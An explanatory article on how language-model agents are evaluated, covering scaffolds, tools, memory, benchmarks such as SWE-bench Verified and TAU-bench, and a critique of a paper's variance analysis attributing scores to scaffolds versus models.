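# Evaluating language-model agents together with their tools, memory and code execution

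## What an agent consists of and what a test of it measures

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. It can search files, run commands, query a database or browse the web, and each step depends on the result of the one before. The language model itself only takes text as input and produces text as output. Another program, called the scaffold, assembles the model's input, carries out the operations the model requests, records what has happened and determines when to stop. One model running in one scaffold makes one agent. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two well-known scaffolds for programming.

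Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for accepting or rejecting each result. They usually report the pass rate, the share of attempts that the rule accepts. This rate measures the whole agent, and part of the agent's success or failure may come from the scaffold. Yet AI companies quote pass rates when they release a new model, and readers tend to take them as facts about that model. Published estimates conflict on how much the scaffold contributes and on whether anyone can measure its contribution for agents built in very different ways.

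The vocabulary is unsettled too. Many papers call the scaffold a "harness". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms but also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that runs the test. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tools and format that the model works from, and "harness" for the program that runs the agent.

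### One coding task, step by step

A small task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, involves all the parts of an agent. Django, a Python library for building websites, checks new usernames against a pattern. The pattern ended in a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The human fix, reprinted in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), changed two lines of one file so that the pattern matches only at the very end of the name. The run that follows is hypothetical, but it uses the mechanics of Codex, which Bolin (2026) described from the developer's side in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

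Before the agent starts, the evaluation framework (the software that sets up tasks, runs agents on them and scores the results) opens an isolated computing space, called a container, that holds the unrepaired Django code. The code in its container is the environment, which is what the agent acts on. The framework then passes the text of the bug report to the scaffold.

The scaffold builds the first input. In Codex this is a list that contains general instructions, often written for the particular model; definitions of the available tools; a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission; a message naming the current folder and the command shell; and finally the task. The model returns either a closing message or a tool call. Here it would probably call the shell tool with a command that searches the code for "UsernameValidator". The call is structured text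 and does nothing to Django until the scaffold runs it. The scaffold can also refuse the call or return an error.

Suppose the scaffold runs the tool call and captures the output, which is a file path and some line numbers. It then appends both the call and the output to the list and sends the whole list to the model. Codex resends everything because it keeps each request independent of the last, so the model has only what the scaffold sends it. In further rounds, the agent opens the file, changes the two patterns and runs a few lines of Python to check that a name with a trailing line break now fails. When the model returns a message with no tool call, Codex treats the turn as finished.

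Scoring begins only at this point. The framework takes the changes to the code as a patch, a list of altered lines, and runs two sets of tests that the model never saw. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass on a correct repair. Tests in the second pass both before and after a correct repair, and detect damage to the rest of Django. The agent solves the task only if every test passes, and its closing message doesn't affect the score. Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript (the log of everything the agent did) from the outcome. A booking agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the grader looks for the reservation in the database.

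Published experiments have the same layers, often from different makers. For a test on the Terminal-Bench benchmark, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) connected one of Alibaba's Qwen models to version 2.1.211 of Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. The test ran in Docker containers under the Harbor evaluation framework. Claude Code does not expose all the model's settings, so the experimenters added a small program to fix their values.

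### What tools, memory, retrieval and code execution do

A component is any part of the scaffold that a developer could remove or replace, such as the shell tool in the Django run. The definition given to the model specifies the arguments a call must have, and the tool's code carries out valid calls. A tool has an effect even when the model never calls it, because its description takes up space in every input. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), therefore classifies tools mainly under action but also under the context that the model reads. Many scaffolds accept outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Codex's sandbox, which limits what a command can access, covers Codex's own shell tool but not these outside tools, which must enforce their own limits.

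Memory determines what information from earlier steps remains available to the model. Every model has a context window, a maximum length for input and output together, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter list that represents it. Other scaffolds drop old command output, or store notes and files outside the input and retrieve them later. The model cannot use a fact that the scaffold has discarded unless the agent looks it up again.

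Retrieval picks material that the model has not yet seen. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the source of SWE-bench Verified, showed how much results can depend on retrieval, even in a set-up with no loop. Its codebases averaged 438,000 lines, far too many for one input, so a word-matching search program chose some files and the model wrote its patch in a single attempt. With a typical limit on input length, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Claude 2, the best model in the original test, solved 1.96% of the problems this way and 4.8% when given exactly the files that the human repair had changed. No real user could supply that list in advance, so the higher figure is closer to an upper limit than to a realistic result. In an agent, retrieval happens inside the loop, where the model requests a search, reads the results and requests another.

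Code execution lets an agent check facts that the model would otherwise have to guess. For example, an agent that has written a pattern for validating usernames can run it on an invalid username to see whether the pattern rejects it. Running the code in a sandbox protects the machine and, as Guo and colleagues point out, makes runs reproducible.

### A notation for the whole

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) represents an agent as H[M], a model M inside a scaffold H. The environment and the success criteria are outside H. The paper divides the scaffold into six functions, which the Django task can illustrate.

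| Function | What the scaffold does | In the Django task |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Turns raw feedback into text that the model can use | Formats the search output |
| Context | Selects and arranges instructions, history, tool descriptions and memory | Builds the input for each call |
| Control | Coordinates model calls, retries, recovery, delegation and stopping | Calls the model again after each result; stops at the closing message |
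| Act | Maps the model's proposals to operations | Runs the shell command |
| Update | Stores memory and files between steps | Adds the call and its output to the history |
| Govern | Enforces permissions and budgets, checks results, hands over the final state | Blocks writing outside the permitted folders |

At step t the environment produces a raw signal xₜ, such as the full output of a command. With μₜ for the scaffold's memory and g for the goal, the scaffold computes an observation oₜ = Observe(xₜ, μₜ) and then an input cₜ = Context(g, o₁…oₜ, μₜ). The model generates a proposal yₜ from cₜ, and the scaffold decides what to do with it, which may lead to one action on the environment, several, or none. The model therefore never interacts with the environment directly. Its input passes through Observe and Context, and its output passes through Act and Govern. Guo and colleagues arrive at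 nearly the same six parts under other names, which suggests that the division doesn't just reflect one team's preference. The parts are still defined by function, and a single piece of code can perform two of the functions.

### Four benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a filtered version of the 2,294 problems that Jimenez and colleagues collected from public Python projects. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. The username bug is typical of these problems, and it also shows why OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026. Given little more than the task's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact lines changed in the repair, evidently from its training data. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently, and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. It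 recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later found that frontier models' pass rate on the public part of that benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, and according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each contains a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution that proves the task possible. One task is to build the Linux kernel from its source code. Others listed in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) range from modernising a COBOL program, rated easy, to repairing the OCaml language's memory management, rated hard. The benchmark comes with a plain scaffold, Terminus 2, but using it is optional. On version 2.1, *Occamy-1.0* (2026) ran its model in Terminus 2, whereas *LongHorizon-Harness*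 used Claude Code, so the difference between their pass rates reflects the scaffolds as well as the models.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 466 questions that are tedious rather than hard for people. One question asks how many patients a clinical trial on acne had enrolled in early 2018, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The scorer accepts only the correct answer, 90, allowing for differences in formatting. When the benchmark appeared, people answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. The test prescribes no tools, so each team supplies its own. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which runs the 165 questions with public answers, therefore lists both a scaffold and a model in every row.

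TAU-bench, or *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), tests agents on customer-service tasks. The agent has database tools and a written company policy, and a second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, but she also wants to hear both amounts. The policy permits a single return or exchange per delivered order. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change in the final database and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It would also pass if it made the return without asking for the confirmation that the policy requires, a gap that Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

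They also introduced a stricter measure than the pass rate, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. With c successes in n trials, the estimate for one task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. The benchmark has since gained a telecom domain and several corrections, though *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, still found tasks in it that no agent can solve.

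### From a prompting method to an interface

The loop in the Django example goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted PaLM-540B, without retraining it, using a few worked examples in which written thoughts alternate with actions and their results. For factual questions, the model could take three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer. Thoughts plus actions beat actions alone on both question sets (27.4% against 25.7% on one, 60.9% against 58.9% on the other), although reasoning without actions did slightly better on the first, at 29.4%. The gains were larger in simulated household and shopping tasks. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced success on the household tasks to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, and found that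 swapping in synonyms could disrupt performance. This critique disputes the explanation for the gains, but the loop is still used. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes Terminus 2, running GPT-5.5, as a ReAct-style loop that sends keystrokes to a terminal.

In *AgentBench*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) used such loops to test 27 models in eight environments, including an operating system, a database, a card game and a web shop. They gave every model the same plain prompting because they considered this the easiest, cheapest and most common way to deploy an agent. Differences in score therefore looked like differences between models. They also attributed failures to the models. When a model's output broke the required format or named an action that did not exist, they put it down mostly to poor instruction-following.

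A year later Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, treated the same sort of failure as a fault in the interface's design. They kept the model fixed and changed what they called the agent-computer interface, the commands available to the model and the format of the results. Their file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time. Their edit command checks the syntax of each change and, if the check fails, discards the change and explains why. If the model's output is malformed, it gets an error message and another try. On 300 SWE-bench problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% with an ordinary Linux shell and 18.0% with the new interface. One search tool, modelled on those that human programmers use, lowered the agent's score to 12.0%, from 15.7% with no special search tool, because the model tended to page through every hit until the budget or the context window ran out.

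### Three questions behind one score

*AgentBench* and *SWE-agent* both score models working inside a scaffold, but they measure different things. In *AgentBench*, Liu and colleagues varied the model and kept the rest fixed to measure how good the models were. In *SWE-agent*, Yang and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the interface to measure what the interface adds. A company choosing a coding assistant needs to know how good the whole agent is, but not which part its success comes from.

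The question about the agent is the easiest to answer, given enough attempts at tasks that resemble the intended work. The other two questions need comparisons, and the result of each comparison holds for the conditions tested. AgentBench ranks models under one plain style of prompting, but a model that performs poorly with that style might do well in a scaffold designed for it. Yang and colleagues measured their seven-point gain with GPT-4 Turbo. They also ran Claude 3 Opus in the new interface, where it solved 13.0% of tasks, but their main comparison includes no shell-only run for that model, so how much the interface helped it is unknown.

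A test of a bare model raises only one of the three questions, the one about the model. The examiner sends a prompt, the model returns an answer, and a grader marks it. There is no separate agent to assess and no tool or memory store to remove. The wording of the prompt can still shift the result, as Mialon and colleagues note of older benchmarks, but it does so once, in a text that anyone can read and copy. A scaffold affects every step, and what it does at one step changes what the model reads at the next. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Psychometrics* that a model needs a scaffold to function as an agent at all. A test of an agent therefore raises all three questions, and a single pass rate merges the answers. Zhang and colleagues, who ran several models in each of four scaffolds, cite controlled studies in which changing only the scaffold altered the ranking of the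 models.

Even a single solved task may not show which part of the agent was responsible. An agent that repairs Django's username pattern may have found the faulty line with its search tool, or its model may have known the repair from training, as Gemini 3 Flash did. The hidden tests pass in both cases. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in GAIA, where a model may have memorised evidence that another agent has to fetch from the web. To find out whether the search tool was responsible, someone has to read the log or rerun the task without the tool.

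## The argument that an agent's score belongs to model and scaffold together

A log can sometimes show which part of an agent solved one task. When agents are compared by their pass rates over hundreds of tasks, the question is how much of the difference comes from their models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026, a different group from the one behind *When Agents Fail*) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold often contributes more than the model. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis, after the term for whichever limit is holding a result back. The thesis applies to long tasks, with many rounds of tool use and error recovery, and to frontier models of similar ability. They conclude from this that a leaderboard cannot validly rank models unless every entry states its scaffold.

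### The scaffold as a controller

The theoretical part of the argument comes from control theory, which studies systems that use measurements to correct themselves. A thermostat is closed-loop because it adjusts the heating in response to the room's temperature, while a heater on a timer is open-loop because the temperature has no effect on it. Zhang and colleagues treat the scaffold as the controller and the model as a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action.

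Their notation describes much the same loop as *When Agents Fail* does. The scaffold selects an input c(sₜ) from the agent's state sₜ (its history and stored memory), and the model generates an action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | c(sₜ)). The scaffold then combines the old state, the action and the environment's response into the next state, sₜ₊₁. If the scaffold drops the output of a failed test, the model cannot react to the failure.

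Three properties of this loop are supposed to explain why scaffolds matter so much on long tasks:

- **Stability.** A run is stable if its expected distance from the goal never grows. With V(s) for the distance between state s and the nearest state that satisfies the goal, the condition is E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ] ≤ V(sₜ) at every step.
- **Context drift.** This is how far the model's input has moved from its starting content: δₜ = D_KL(pₜ‖p₀). Here pₜ is the distribution of embeddings (numerical codes for pieces of text) of the input at step t. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate.
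- **Control lag.** If the scaffold detects an error at step t_d and the correction reaches the model at step t_c, the lag is τ = t_c − t_d.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure any of the three in their experiment, though they built scaffolds meant to differ in all of them. They propose measures for others to report: how often an agent recovers from an error within k steps, what fraction of the relevant files and tests is still in the input, and the lag itself. They also describe, but have not run, a stress test that would shuffle retrieved text and slightly alter numbers in tool output.

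They describe control lag, stability and context drift as properties of the scaffold, not the model. That seems right for control lag, since the scaffold alone controls when errors are passed on. But stability also depends on the model, because sₜ₊₁ depends on the action the model generates. In the same scaffold, a model that writes a better edit brings the agent closer to the goal. Context drift can be necessary to solve the task. An agent has to open the file with the faulty line, and this moves its input away from where it started.

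The theory also does not settle the main claim. It explains why every model needs a scaffold and how a bad scaffold can lower a good model's score. But if all the scaffolds in use were about equally good, differences in score would still come mostly from the models. Whether scaffolds vary more than models is an empirical question.

### Splitting the spread of scores

Zhang and colleagues first looked at public results on SWE-bench Pro. In one standard scaffold, six leading models all scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, a narrower gap than the one between Claude Opus 4.5's 45.9% in that scaffold and its 55.4% in Claude Code. Public scaffolds differ in many ways at once, so the group also ran a controlled experiment.

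They put three models (GLM-5.1 from Z.ai, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot AI) into each of three scaffolds. Each model-scaffold pair attempted the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, with at most 50 steps per task. The minimal scaffold keeps the whole history in the input, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call. The improved scaffold summarises older steps, retrieves the five most relevant ones, shortens the tool descriptions and retries failed calls. The full scaffold adds a self-check at every step, a detector for repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier saved state. The pass rates, in percent, were as follows.

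| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Mean | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The paper's formula splits the variance of such a grid into three parts. With B(M, H) for the pass rate of model M in scaffold H,

Var(B) = Var_M(E_H[B]) + Var_H(E_M[B]) + interaction.

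E_H[B] is one model's average over the scaffolds, so the first term measures how far apart the models' averages are. The second term does the same for the scaffolds. The interaction is what remains after subtracting both effects.

The scaffold accounts for 88% of the variance in this grid, the model for 3% and the interaction between them for the rest. The scaffold averages differ from the overall mean of 58.1% by −4.9, −0.1 and +5.1 points, a mean square of 16.7 squared points. The model averages differ from it by +0.1, +0.9 and −0.9 points, a mean square of 0.6. The interaction is the part of each score that the separate model and scaffold effects don't explain. For example, adding GLM-5.1's small advantage and the full scaffold's large one to the overall mean predicts 63.2%, but the pair scored 65.5%, a difference of 2.3 points. The mean square of all nine such differences is 1.8.

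Zhang and colleagues report a ratio of 7.8 between scaffold variance and model variance, but dividing 16.7 by 0.6 gives nearly 30 (29.7 from the unrounded values). They divide the average variance across scaffolds for each model (18.48) by the average variance across models in each scaffold (2.37). Both averages include an interaction between model and scaffold, because GLM-5.1 gained 13 points from the minimal to the full scaffold while the other two models gained 8.5. The first average is the scaffold effect plus the interaction (16.67 + 1.81), and the second is the model effect plus the same interaction (0.56 + 1.81). The interaction is a small part of the first average but three quarters of the second. The paper uses the same two abbreviations for the averages and for the separate effects, so the discrepancy is easy to miss.

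So 7.8 is the more cautious of the two ratios. The thesis, that the scaffold term and the interaction together outweigh the model term, is worded less cautiously because it credits the whole interaction to the scaffold. If models and scaffolds had equal separate effects, any interaction at all would support the thesis. In this grid, the scaffold term is so large that the wording makes no difference.

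### What the grid can support

Zhang and colleagues picked models with nearly equal coding scores on a public leaderboard, LLM Stats (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), so the models had little chance to differ. The variance formula depends heavily on this choice. If each of Kimi's scores had been 15 points lower, the model term would have been 60 squared points instead of 0.6, and the scaffold term would still have been 16.7. The selection is legitimate because the thesis covers only comparable models, and buyers do often choose between close rivals, but the 3% is largely a result of that selection. Zhang and colleagues also concede that closeness on a leaderboard depends on the scaffolds used to produce its scores, so nobody yet has a clean test of which models are comparable.

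The scaffolds, by contrast, were likely to differ a lot, because one of them was deliberately bare. Without it, moving from the improved to the full scaffold adds 9.0, 5.0 and 1.5 points to the three models' scores, and the same calculation gives a ratio of about 3.3. The scaffolds people use in practice may differ even less. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks and found differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds for the same model. The number of tokens (the units of text that models process) used per solved task differed far more, by a factor of up to 40. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that variance across scaffolds has no definite value until someone specifies which scaffolds to sample.

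Even the full scaffold may not be a good one. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* page lists the developer's own result on all of SWE-bench Verified, 80.2% averaged over ten runs, in a simple scaffold adapted from SWE-agent with six tools. The same model's best score in the grid was 60.5%. The grid used only a sample of the tasks, but Zhang and colleagues drew it to match the benchmark's mix of difficulty, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 20 points. One possible cause is the 4,096-token limit on each model output, which applied in all three scaffolds. If something in the set-up lowered all three models' scores, the grid can't show how they would compare without it.

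The tasks also do not fit the thesis very well. The thesis is about long tasks, but 91 of the 100 are rated as taking under an hour. They also come from a benchmark that OpenAI had stopped reporting three months before the paper appeared. *Mingbird* (2026), a later test of scaffolds around small models that run on a user's own computer, points out that the thesis was stated only for long tasks and frontier models.

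Chance also affects the scores. Each score in the grid comes from 200 attempts, so its standard error is at most √(0.25/200), or 3.5 points. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate that endless repetition on the same tasks would give. Of the nine gaps in the grid between two models in the same scaffold, eight are 3 points or less and the ninth is 5.

No score moved by more than one point between the two runs, which is closer agreement than that limit suggests. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each agent ten times on all 500 tasks of the benchmark and found standard deviations between runs of 0.7 to 1.8 points. That would correspond to roughly 1.6 to 4 points on 100 tasks. They used other models, and the three in the grid may be more consistent.

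Repeating the same 100 tasks, though, cannot show how the models would have scored on another 100. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model's varying answers to one question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. More runs reduce only prediction noise. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, when two models attempt the same N questions once each, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about √(p(1−p)/N), where p is the pass rate. For 100 tasks and a pass rate near one half, that is 5 points. A second run lowers it to between 3.5 and 5 points, depending on how much of the noise is prediction noise. None of the nine gaps between models is clearly larger than that.

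The evidence for the scaffold effect is stronger. All three models improved at both steps, and the average gain from minimal to full was 10 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. But the grid cannot provide a reliable ratio. Three identical models would produce the paper's average model variance of 2.37 if each score had a standard error of only 1.9 points, so the ratio's denominator could be entirely noise.

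### Six reversals out of nine

GPT-5.4 came first in the minimal scaffold, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds, and the order reversed in six of the nine comparisons. They treat this as evidence of a real interaction between model and scaffold.

Six reversals is the maximum, because two models can finish in only two orders, so at least two of the three scaffolds must agree and each pair of models can reverse at most twice. But if the three models were equally good and luck decided every ranking, there would still be 4.5 reversals on average, and all six would occur in 17 cases out of 36, or 47% of the time. Two of the six also depend on a single attempt. In the improved scaffold, Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 59.0% to 58.5%, a difference of one success in 200 attempts. In the first run they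 had tied at 59.

The reversals show that testing in just one of the scaffolds could have put any of the three models first, depending on the scaffold. That is a good reason to distrust small gaps on a leaderboard. But the reversals aren't good evidence that particular models suit particular scaffolds, because equally good models tested on small samples would produce much the same results.

An experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues gives strong evidence that model and scaffold interact, although it was designed to study noise. In R2E-Gym, a scaffold used to train DeepSWE-preview, that model solved 34.4% of the tasks and Mistral's Devstral-2 solved 34.9%. In the researchers' own minimal scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% and Devstral-2 solved 63.5%. The gap grew from half a point to 32 points, over 500 tasks and ten runs. Adding a model effect to a scaffold effect could not have predicted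 this change. The argument may not cover this pair, because their scores are far apart in the minimal scaffold, but the result shows that interactions can be very large.

### Holding the scaffold fixed or varying it

Zhang and colleagues accept two ways of comparing models. A fixed-scaffold comparison, which they call a locked harness, runs every model in the same specified scaffold. A crossed design runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. The smallest crossed design has two models and two scaffolds, and the scaffolds must differ in something likely to matter, such as how they compress the history or report errors.

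For a crossed design, they recommend reporting the variances, the number of reversals and partial eta-squared. Partial eta-squared is the interaction's sum of squares divided by the interaction and error sums of squares added together. Unlike a count of reversals, it compares the interaction with the noise, although it tends to be too high in small grids.

A fixed scaffold needs far fewer runs, but the crossed grid cost only $216 for 1,800 attempts, or 12 cents each. Detecting small differences would cost much more. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an experimenter would need about nine runs of all 500 tasks per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. For nine agents, that comes to 40,500 attempts, or roughly $4,900 at the same price, and the repeated runs would reduce only the uncertainty caused by variation between runs.

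In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, a position paper first posted in February 2026, Zhu, Sun and colleagues argue that the scaffold should be standardised whenever the purpose is to compare models. Benchmarks would keep their own tasks, tools and subject matter. A shared framework would determine how the scaffold words its general instructions, stores the history, defines tools and reads the model's output. Companies could still design their products however they liked.

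Their examples show that small differences can affect a score. A strict parser rejects a tool call with an extra comma, while a lenient one repairs it. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use, gives the model about 200 words of instructions, whereas smolagents, Hugging Face's general-purpose scaffold, gives it more than 2,000, including worked examples and a planning procedure. The environment can also change an agent's answer. One question asked for the richest billionaire, as of April 2025, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. Using saved web pages, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered Zhang Yiming. With the same prompts and tools on the live web, it found an outdated summary and answered Zhong Shanshan.

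Zhu and colleagues compare their proposed standard to a wind tunnel, which holds air density, temperature and speed constant so that engineers can compare wing shapes. They also mention motor racing, where rules about the rest of the car make engines easier to compare. They would update the standard in numbered versions, label each score with its version and compare scores only within the same version. They recommend starting with smolagents, which the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has already used for several benchmarks.

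They also explain why Claude Code and Codex are unsuitable as the common scaffold. Each company has tuned its product to its own models, and sometimes its models to the product. Testing a competitor's model in one of these products would partly measure how well it works with a scaffold built for other models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* likewise recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best agents can do.

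The proposal's weak point is its claim that, with everything else fixed, differences in score reflect the models themselves. As with AgentBench, they reflect the models in one particular scaffold, and another scaffold could rank them differently. Someone who had chosen R2E-Gym as the fixed scaffold would have concluded that Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview were equally good. Zhu and colleagues would also let researchers use their own scaffolds if these followed the same rules for model access, tool calls and memory, and they say the scores would remain directly comparable. Their own evidence on instructions and planning makes that doubtful, because scaffolds that share all three rules could still contain very different instructions.

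A shared interface can also put one model at a disadvantage. Epoch AI cites a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax that TAU-bench scores differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own programming interface and the standard one that most evaluators use. Testing every model with the same scaffold therefore does not guarantee each a fair chance. A crossed design can at least reveal when the choice of scaffold favours one model.

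### Whether the parts can be separated at all

A more basic objection is that measuring the model's contribution separately is a category error, because people only ever use a model together with a scaffold and its contribution doesn't exist on its own. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection themselves and accept it as a description of deployment. They reply that comparing models has a different purpose and requires isolating the model's contribution. Readers need to know which scaffold produced a score if they are going to use it to rank models.

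The reply works for differences between scores, but not for a single score. GLM-5.1 in the full scaffold solved 65.5% of the tasks. The agent would have solved none if either the model or the scaffold had been missing, so there is no correct way to divide the 65.5 points between them. Replacing GLM-5.1 with Kimi K2.6 in the same scaffold lowered the measured score by 5 points, and that comparison makes sense without dividing either score. The variance formula also divides up only the differences between scores in a grid.

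The objection is strongest when a company has trained a model for its own scaffold, because a neutral scaffold removes something the developers built the model to rely on. Evaluators can still compare the model with others, but the result may have little to do with how anyone will use it.

Which side is right depends on what the reader wants to know. The objectors are right for a company choosing a coding assistant, which only needs to know how good the whole agent is. Anyone who wants to know which model is better needs a comparison like the one Zhu and colleagues propose, reported with the scaffold's name and ideally repeated on a second scaffold to check the result. Finding out what a scaffold adds requires an experiment that changes the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues are right about this method, but their grid is too small and selective to establish how large the effect usually is. *How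 good is your harness?* addresses the same question with leaderboard data and estimates that picking the best scaffold gains about as much as picking the best model.

They want each scaffold disclosed on a standard card, and the case for disclosure does not depend on their thesis. Suppose scaffolds typically moved scores by only 3 points, far less than the difference between a strong model and a weak one. An undisclosed change of scaffold could still reorder several of the six leading models on SWE-bench Pro, which were less than 5 points apart.

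## Running unlike agents under one evaluation framework

Both a fixed-scaffold comparison and a crossed design require software that can run many agents on many benchmarks, but the developers of both rarely planned for this. One benchmark supplies a shell in a container, another a live browser, another a customer database. If evaluators write separate code for every pairing, m benchmarks and n agents need m × n pieces of code. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, cut this to m + n with Harbor, a common layer to which each benchmark and each agent connects once. In May 2026 Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks, which required roughly 100 connections instead of at least 1,760.

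### How the parts connect

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) requires a scaffold to provide only one Python function, which takes a task's input and returns a set of responses. The scaffold's developer decides what happens inside the function, including the loop, the tools and the memory. The benchmark provides the tasks, any necessary files and the scoring procedure. HAL passes the input to the agent, enforces the time limit, collects the responses and scores them, so the benchmark needs no code for any particular agent.

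To keep one attempt from affecting another, HAL can run each task in its own Docker container or on its own Microsoft Azure virtual machine, which it deletes afterwards. It also separates the agent's software libraries from the benchmark's, because a benchmark may depend on old versions that a new scaffold cannot use. Running hundreds of virtual machines at once cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

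HAL relies on two outside programs to keep common records. LiteLLM lets the same scaffold call models from different companies, and Weave logs every model call with its token counts and a task label. HAL multiplies the token counts by the listed prices to calculate the cost. Its developers used it to run 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000.

Harbor began as the software for Terminal-Bench. It keeps that benchmark's four-part task format (instruction, environment, tests and reference solution), and programs called adapters translate other benchmarks into that format. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, also offers standard tasks, sandboxes and a log viewer. It comes with a ReAct agent, which Shanghai AI Lab used to test several models on GAIA. HAL's developers say Inspect has limited support for log analysis and parallel runs and none for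 cost comparison, but HAL competes with Inspect.

Two newer systems standardise more of the agent itself. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts every model into the same scaffold on every benchmark. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) introduces General AgentBench, which connects seven benchmarks through the Model Context Protocol. Each benchmark's tools run on their own server, and a host program shows the agent one combined list of tools and sends each call to the right server.

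| Framework | Held fixed | Left free |
|---|---|---|
| HAL | Interface, logging, cost calculation | Model and scaffold |
| Inspect | Task format, sandboxing, log viewer | Model and scaffold |
| Harbor | Four-part task format, sandboxing | Model and scaffold |
| UniACE | Scaffold, step limit, randomness setting | Model; live or saved web pages |
| General AgentBench | Combined tool list and how agents call it | Model |

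None of these frameworks controls what happens on a model provider's servers. On the day DeepSeek released a new version of its R1 model, the hosting company Together AI began serving it under the old version's name, so evaluations from before and after that day tested different models. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other hosts, could serve a model at different numerical precisions from one call to the next. HAL's developers also found that "high" reasoning effort means 4,096 tokens in LiteLLM's default for Anthropic's models and an undisclosed amount for OpenAI's. If a provider refuses a request because of a rate limit and the scaffold doesn't report the error, the framework records a wrong answer.

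### Specialised and general scaffolds in HAL

Besides running existing scaffolds, HAL's developers built a general one for several benchmarks. It can search the web, read pages, run Python and shell commands, edit files and query a model that interprets images. It makes a new plan every four steps and stops after 200 steps. The developers built it with smolagents, the library that the position paper on standardisation recommended as a starting point, so its results are also a test of that recommendation.

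CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code behind each of 45 published papers, and the agent must get it running and answer questions about the results. In HAL's summary, the specialised scaffold, CORE-Agent, beats the general scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons that keep the model the same. In the full results, it wins 10 if both scaffolds run the January 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, and 9 if the general scaffold's result comes from the May version. If the two scaffolds were equally good and the comparisons independent, CORE-Agent would have a 7% chance of winning at least 9 and a 2% chance of winning at least 10. Its average advantage is about 5 percentage points, or two papers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did better in the general scaffold, reproducing 17 papers there and 11 in CORE-Agent.

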